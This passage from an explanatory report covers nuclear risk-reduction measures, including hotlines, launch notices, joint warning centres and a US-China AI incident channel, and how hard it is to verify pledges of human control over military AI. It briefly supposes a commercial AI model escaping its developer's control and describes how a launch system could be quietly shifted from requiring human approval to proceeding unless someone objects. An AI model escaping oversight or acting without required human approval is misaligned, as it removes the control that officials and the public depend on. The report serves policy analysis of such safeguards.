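Regular audits could catch problems between reviews. The U.S. Code's *Annual assessment of cyber resiliency of nuclear command and control system* (2021) already requires a yearly assessment of how well the nuclear command system could withstand cyberattacks. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General also examined whether commanders could still control nuclear forces after an attack, but its *Evaluation of DoD's Ability to Maintain Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (2025) is classified, with no redacted version. Kimball also wants independent audits of AI in nuclear operations. Members of Congress with security clearances could read the results even if the public could not.

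Audits of AI would have to be far more frequent than fail-safe reviews, which the United States has held about 30 years apart. Retraining a program or connecting it to a new sensor can change its behaviour, so it would need a new audit each time before officers relied on it again.

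## Data exchange and joint monitoring between nuclear-armed states

A country's officers may detect a rocket they cannot explain, however carefully the country reviews its own safeguards. The country that launched the rocket knows whether it is a test, and could announce the launch in advance, answer questions during the alarm, or post officers to a shared centre where both sides compare sensor data. Washington and Moscow have tried or planned all of these. But a government that had launched a real attack would have a strong reason to lie.

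### What a rival's information is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much information from a rival should change an estimate, just as it does for a second sensor. Suppose officers detect a single rocket and put the chance that it is an attack at 50% (again an invented figure). Further information should change their estimate only if its likelihood depends on whether the rocket is an attack.

| What officers learn | How often, if the rocket is harmless | How often, if it is an attack | Chance of attack afterwards |
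|---|---|---|---|
| The rival promptly denies an attack | 95% | 80% | 46% |
| The rival does not answer | 5% | 20% | 80% |
| An earlier notice matches the rocket | 90% | 1% | 1% |
| No earlier notice matches the rocket | 10% | 99% | 91% |

If officers call a rival on a hotline to ask about a suspected attack, a denial changes little because an attacker would probably deny it too. An unanswered call does more harm because officers may take the silence as a sign of attack, so a hotline that nobody answers can be worse than none. If they already know that the rival never answers quickly, they learn nothing from the silence, and an estimated 50% chance of attack stays at 50%.

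Advance notice of a launch is much better evidence of peaceful intent than an assurance given afterward, since an attacker would have had to plan the strike around a launch it had already announced. But once notices are routine, a launch without one looks suspicious, even if a clerical error is the reason it is missing. In 1995, Norway notified Moscow that it would launch a research rocket, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews.

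Launch notices do not help when a software fault makes a warning system show missiles that do not exist. Officers would then want to know what another country's sensors had detected, and a shared monitoring centre could provide that information. Because the foreign data would come from different satellites, radars and software, they might reveal a fault common to all of a country's own sensors. Years of comparing data on routine launches would also show how accurate the partner's data normally were, although an attacker could still send accurate data for years before sending false data.

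### Hotlines and risk-reduction centres

During the Cuban Missile Crisis, some messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took many hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link. It used teleprinters rather than telephones so that leaders would have a written text and time to translate it. In the 1967 Middle East war, President Johnson used the link to explain why American carrier aircraft were heading towards a damaged US ship, a movement that Soviet commanders might have misread. The two countries later added satellite links, fax and email. The link still exists, although the Kremlin's spokesman said in November 2024 that it was not in use.

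A little-known 1971 agreement deals more directly with false warnings. It requires each country to notify the other immediately if its warning system detects unidentified objects or shows signs of interference, and this could create a risk of nuclear war. A doubtful launch report from an AI program would seem to require notification. The agreement has no expiry date, but each government judges for itself when the risk is serious enough. Officers in the middle of an alarm may also not want to reveal that their sensors are giving unclear readings.

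In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow, which began work the following year. Staff on duty around the clock exchange messages in fixed formats, mostly routine notices required by arms control agreements. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can’t Give Up on Arms Control Now*, neither the hotline nor the centers arose from a formal treaty, which helps explain why they have outlived several treaties.

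The centres are also a precedent for reporting computer incidents. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use them for messages about cyberattacks, and in October 2016 the Obama administration sent a warning through them about interference in the American election. The message arrived, but receiving a warning this way gives a state no particular reason to admit involvement.

### Launch notifications

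A 1988 agreement requires Washington and Moscow to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching any intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, and to specify the launch and impact areas. The agreement does not cover shorter-range missiles, but Russia still notified the United States about 30 minutes before it fired its new Oreshnik missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in November 2024. The missile was not carrying a nuclear warhead, though it can carry one, and American sensors would have detected the launch with or without the notice.

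The Hague Code of Conduct, agreed in 2002, extends the idea to more than 140 countries. Members promise to announce launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets and to publish yearly summaries of their programmes. The promise is political rather than legal. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and India have joined, but China, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have not.

India and Pakistan agreed in 2005 to give each other at least three days' notice of ballistic missile tests. The agreement excluded cruise missiles, and in March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed one that landed in Pakistan. The two armies had a hotline, but India did not publicly admit the accident until two days later. Pakistan did not retaliate. In May 2025, senior officers used the same hotline to arrange a ceasefire.

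China and Russia signed a launch notification agreement in 2009 and extended it in 2020 for ten years. China has no such agreement with the United States, although it gave Washington some notice before it fired a long-range missile into the Pacific in 2024. China held another Pacific test in July 2026, according to Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania.

In August 2026 the United States and 40 other countries called on all states to give at least a day's notice of long-range missile and space launches. Russia's foreign ministry criticised the appeal, according to the Russian state outlet RT (*В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет*, 2026). Moscow said it did not consider the appeal addressed to it (Ведомости, *МИД заявил о несостоятельности призывов США уведомлять о пусках ракет*, 2026). That position would make sense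 if Moscow thinks its existing agreements are enough. The timing suggests that the appeal was aimed mainly at China.

### Two joint warning centres

Before 2000, officials feared that old computers would misread the new date and that this might make warning systems fail or show false attacks. Russia had broken off military cooperation in the spring of 1999 over NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, but in September it agreed to a temporary joint centre in Colorado. About 20 Russian officers sat beside Americans over the New Year, watched launch information from American sensors and had direct lines to Moscow. The sensors detected Russia firing short-range missiles in its war in Chechnya, and no misunderstanding followed. The centre closed in January.

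This showed that officers from rival nuclear powers could share warning information for a few weeks in a calm period. It was a mild test because both governments expected a technical fault rather than an attack, and only one side supplied data.

In June 2000, Presidents Clinton and Putin signed an agreement to set up a permanent Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow, which was to open within about a year. American and Russian officers would have worked there around the clock, receiving each country's data on missile and space launches almost as they happened. Russia stood to gain more, because gaps had opened in its satellite coverage after the Soviet collapse.

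The centre never opened. The governments could not settle who would pay taxes on the equipment and who would be liable for damage, and then relations worsened over missile defence. Presidents Obama and Medvedev promised in 2009 to revive the project, but did not do so. The tax dispute seems minor, and a government that badly wanted the centre would have found a way around it.

### What survived New START

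New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It had required inspections, notices of changes and, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, an extensive database on the numbers, types and locations of weapons. The two countries exchanged more than 25,000 notices over the treaty's lifetime, an analyst told Michigan Public (2026). Russia stopped sending them in early 2023, and the United States followed, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. If nearly all the notices date from the treaty's first 12 years, the two countries exchanged almost six a day during that period.

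The 1988 agreement on launch notices is separate from these exchanges and has no expiry date, so their end does not cancel it. When Russia suspended New START in 2023, it said it would keep observing the 1988 agreement. On the day New START expired, a Russian military analyst urged both countries to continue the notices, according to TASS's *Russia, US should maintain exchange of ICBM launch notifications*. The governments do not publish the notices, so outsiders cannot check whether each side has kept sending all of them.

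The hotline, the risk-reduction centres, the 1971 agreement and the Hague Code also remain in place, so an officer in Washington or Moscow can still find out whether a rocket matches an announced test. But the two countries no longer receive regular information about where each other's missiles and bombers normally are. Without it, analysts may find it harder to recognise an unusual movement as maintenance, and a program trained on the older data would become less reliable as the forces changed.

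### The US-China channel for AI incidents

In the newest exchange, in September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng that their countries notify each other of national security incidents involving AI (Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). The United States kept export controls on computer chips out of the proposal (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*), which probably made it easier for China to accept.

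Within a week, the U.S. and Chinese governments had both announced an AI dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one has "SI" (super intelligence) where the Chinese one has "AI". The texts agree more closely than the two governments' accounts of the Shenzhen summit in November.

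How the channel will operate is much less clear. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that Bessent said in November that the channel would carry rapid warnings about serious incidents and that the talks would cover testing advanced models before release and keeping people in charge of them. The governments also intend to share good testing practices, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). As of 17 November, public statements did not cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

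It is also unclear whether the channel covers military systems. The first AI dialogue took place within the two countries' trade consultations, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Finance and commerce officials might be the right people to contact if a commercial model escaped its developer's control, but they would be of little use to a warning officer who needed an answer in five minutes, unless they were already connected to the armed forces.

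Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing body to fill some of these gaps. It would agree on definitions of AI incidents, share information routinely, set procedures for notifying the other side, and review incidents afterwards. Military AI would be handled through existing defence channels, including a telephone link and regular talks on safety at sea. In their reading, past dialogues lasted when meetings were regular, the subject was narrow and both sides saw some practical use in attending.

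### The proposals of autumn 2026

Lonergan points out that the new arrangements have no enforcement or verification and limit neither country's AI, so they are not arms control. She would instead judge them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals understand each other's behaviour. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues against treating the dialogue as a negotiation over limits on AI development. It says that even agreed red lines on cyber operations and autonomous military escalation are more than the next phase can deliver.

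Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University propose further safeguards in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026). AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes their proposals. Sisson argues that only people should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications systems. Jiang would forbid AI to attack nuclear command systems autonomously or to decide on nuclear use, and wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control" and a military hotline for AI incidents. Neither government has endorsed the proposals.

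Sisson's rule against machine-initiated attacks would make it less likely that one side mistakes a machine's cyberattack for the start of a nuclear strike, a danger that a pledge about launch decisions does not address. But if an autonomous program did disable a Chinese warning radar, China could not tell whether a person had ordered it, and the rule might lead officers to assume that someone had.

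Jiang's hotline would let one government tell the other that an action was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts that existing military lines would work quickly enough. Chinese officials refused American calls in February 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, according to AsiaOne. Freeman says officials wait for the top leadership to decide on a response, which may take days. A new line would have the same problem unless China authorised duty officers to send at least a holding message.

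Perry World House, which began a project on AI and nuclear risk in November 2026, doubts that Cold War arms control can be adapted to three major nuclear powers, but expects concern about AI to create openings that nuclear diplomacy lacks. It argues that an agreement would not be out of date within months, even if AI changes quickly, because armed forces adopt technology slowly. It adds that commercial companies' testing standards are already partly public, which makes them easier to cite in an agreement than secret military programmes.

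The first reply is convincing for nuclear systems, which militaries modernise over decades. The second is only partly right, because a public standard can specify how to measure false alarms, but not which missile signatures a warning program should recognise or how many false alarms are acceptable. A rival would most want to know those last two details.

China may also have other priorities. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, calls misuse of AI by non-state actors the most promising area for early cooperation, starting with cyberattacks and biological weapons. Talks on those subjects could build the habit of reporting incidents, but would not by themselves involve the people who run nuclear warning systems.

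### What states could exchange

The table lists four kinds of information that these proposals and the older agreements suggest sharing, with a judgement of what each side would hold back.

| Information | Possible use | What a state would probably withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Launch data | Explains a rocket that sensors have really detected | Gaps in its sensor coverage |
| Incident reports | Explain a strange action by a military AI system | What the system was doing, and for whom |
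| Failure modes | Let the other side look for the same fault | Faults it has not yet repaired |
| Testing practices | Reduce errors before a crisis | Results, training data and alarm thresholds |

Sharing information about failure modes would be particularly useful where both countries build on similar models. If American engineers found that their detection program mistook a new commercial rocket for a missile and reported this to China, Chinese engineers could test their own program against the same rocket. They would learn nothing about the American program except that it once had this fault.

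But an adversary could use an unrepaired fault to deceive the system, so no military would disclose one until engineers had fixed it. Even then, the disclosure might reveal how the program works. A 1999 US law also restricts military contacts with China if they would inappropriately expose nuclear operations, among other subjects. American officials would need to keep any exchange general or ask Congress to change the law.

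China and the United States define NC3 differently. Su and colleagues note that in China the term refers mainly to software and applications for command and control, while the American definition includes the infrastructure for awareness, planning, decisions and directing forces. A promise to report incidents "in NC3" could therefore cover a faulty satellite in the United States but not in China.

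### Why a pledge of human control is hard to verify

None of these exchanges would show that a state keeps its promise to leave nuclear decisions to people. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) contrast AI with nuclear weapons, where verification relies on physical measurement. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons coming from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz know of no comparable way to measure how an AI system will behave, and they consider the methods for examining a model's inner workings too immature to settle a dispute.

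Human control is also hard to verify because it depends on the whole arrangement around the program. In a launch system that waits for an officer's approval, an engineer could change one setting so that the system proceeds unless someone objects within three minutes. The room, consoles and crew would look the same, but the officer would have moved from being in the loop to being on the loop. The change could take minutes, and another engineer could reverse it before an inspection.

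Inspectors could use a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from a program's files, to check whether a file had changed. But they would also have to establish that every console was running this program and that no other program could bypass it. They would then have to learn what orders the crew had received. By that point they would know which sensors the system relies on, how it checks codes and how long it waits. An enemy would need this information to disable the system, so a more convincing inspection is also more dangerous for the country that allows it.

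The Federation of American Scientists considers on-site inspections politically implausible for now and describes "Cooperative Technical Means", in which countries would use satellites to count each other's missile launchers and bombers. This might replace part of New START, but it would reveal nothing about software.

### Demonstrations, declarations and exchanges between testers

States could still offer partial evidence of human control, for example by demonstrating a procedure to foreign observers. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare methods of estimating their size, and the experience helped both governments to ratify a treaty limiting such tests. A state might similarly feed a false alert into a training system and let visitors watch officers reject it. The host could protect its secrets by using a mock-up, but visitors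 would then learn only how officers behave in a mock-up, and a state with an automatic system could stage an equally convincing demonstration.

A less demanding measure is for governments to publish their procedures, including whether any AI system has a data link to launch equipment, how many people must approve an order, and whether officers can see sensor data that has not passed through AI. A false declaration would be hard to expose, but defectors, leaks, intercepted communications or, in some countries, legislators' questions could reveal it. A government that lies runs a greater risk of being caught if its statements are detailed than if it makes a general promise of human control, which almost no discovery could contradict.

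Exchanges between testers look more promising because they do not depend on anyone's honesty. If Chinese specialists describe a better way to find faults that two sensors share, American specialists can test whether it works on their own equipment. American officials set a precedent in the early 1960s when they publicly described the coded locks they were fitting to nuclear weapons, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt the idea. They could explain the principle without revealing a design.

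Such exchanges would reduce false warnings but would not prove that either side had kept its pledge. Some officials would object to helping a rival build better military software. That objection is weaker than usual for nuclear warning software, because a country is safer when its rival's warning system makes fewer mistakes. However, better detection software might also help the rival find mobile missiles or submarines.

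The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for cooperative agreements that turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards. Because inspection is difficult, such agreements would do better to start with commitments whose violation other countries would notice immediately, such as answering a hotline, announcing launches and attending meetings of testers.

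### Monitoring by several countries

A warning centre run by many countries would have to work faster than any existing international monitoring body. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization in Vienna collects data from about 300 stations around the world and shares them with its members, including rivals. It has detected every North Korean nuclear test. But it takes an hour or more to produce its first automatic list of events, and it looks for explosions, whereas a warning system would have to detect an attack before the weapons explode.

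A multinational centre would be useful during a 15-minute missile flight only if it released detections automatically, without waiting for its members to agree on what they meant. It would then need very good protection against errors. Unlike a fault in a national warning system, a fault at the centre could alarm several nuclear-armed states at once, and each might then see the others raising their alert levels.

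A harder problem is that a government might suspect, in a crisis, that a rival had corrupted the feed to hide an attack. One solution is a rule that shared data can justify waiting but never launching. False data could then, at worst, delay retaliation. But a country that relied on vulnerable missiles would probably ignore the feed in a crisis.

Crisis communication becomes more complicated as the number of nuclear-armed states grows. Linking every pair of countries takes three hotlines for three countries and 36 for nine. If a radar detected a missile rising from the North Atlantic, it might have come from an American, British, French or Russian submarine, so a denial from Washington would not establish who launched it. *Before the first AI crisis*, by Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian research group, discusses the new US-China line.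 The institute also has a project called CATALINK to build a resilient global system for crisis communication. A common network would avoid the need for 36 separate lines and let one government question several others at once, but it would not make their answers more believable.

States would also be more reluctant to share data if more of them took part. The United States might show Russia a detection that it would not want China to see, because the data could reveal gaps in American satellite coverage. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that China declines to join nuclear disarmament talks while its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian arsenals, and that an earlier round of talks with Washington in November 2023 led to nothing lasting. *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026),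 published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that the leaders of all three countries agreed in Shenzhen in November 2026 that they needed to reduce nuclear risks. The agreement it describes is a statement of principle and does not include a centre or data exchange.

Launch notices would be an easier place to begin. They arrive a day before anyone has to make a decision, and they reveal little because other countries' satellites will see the rocket anyway. Russia already has such agreements with the United States and China. The United States and China have none with each other, and China could sign one without accepting limits on its weapons or admitting inspectors.
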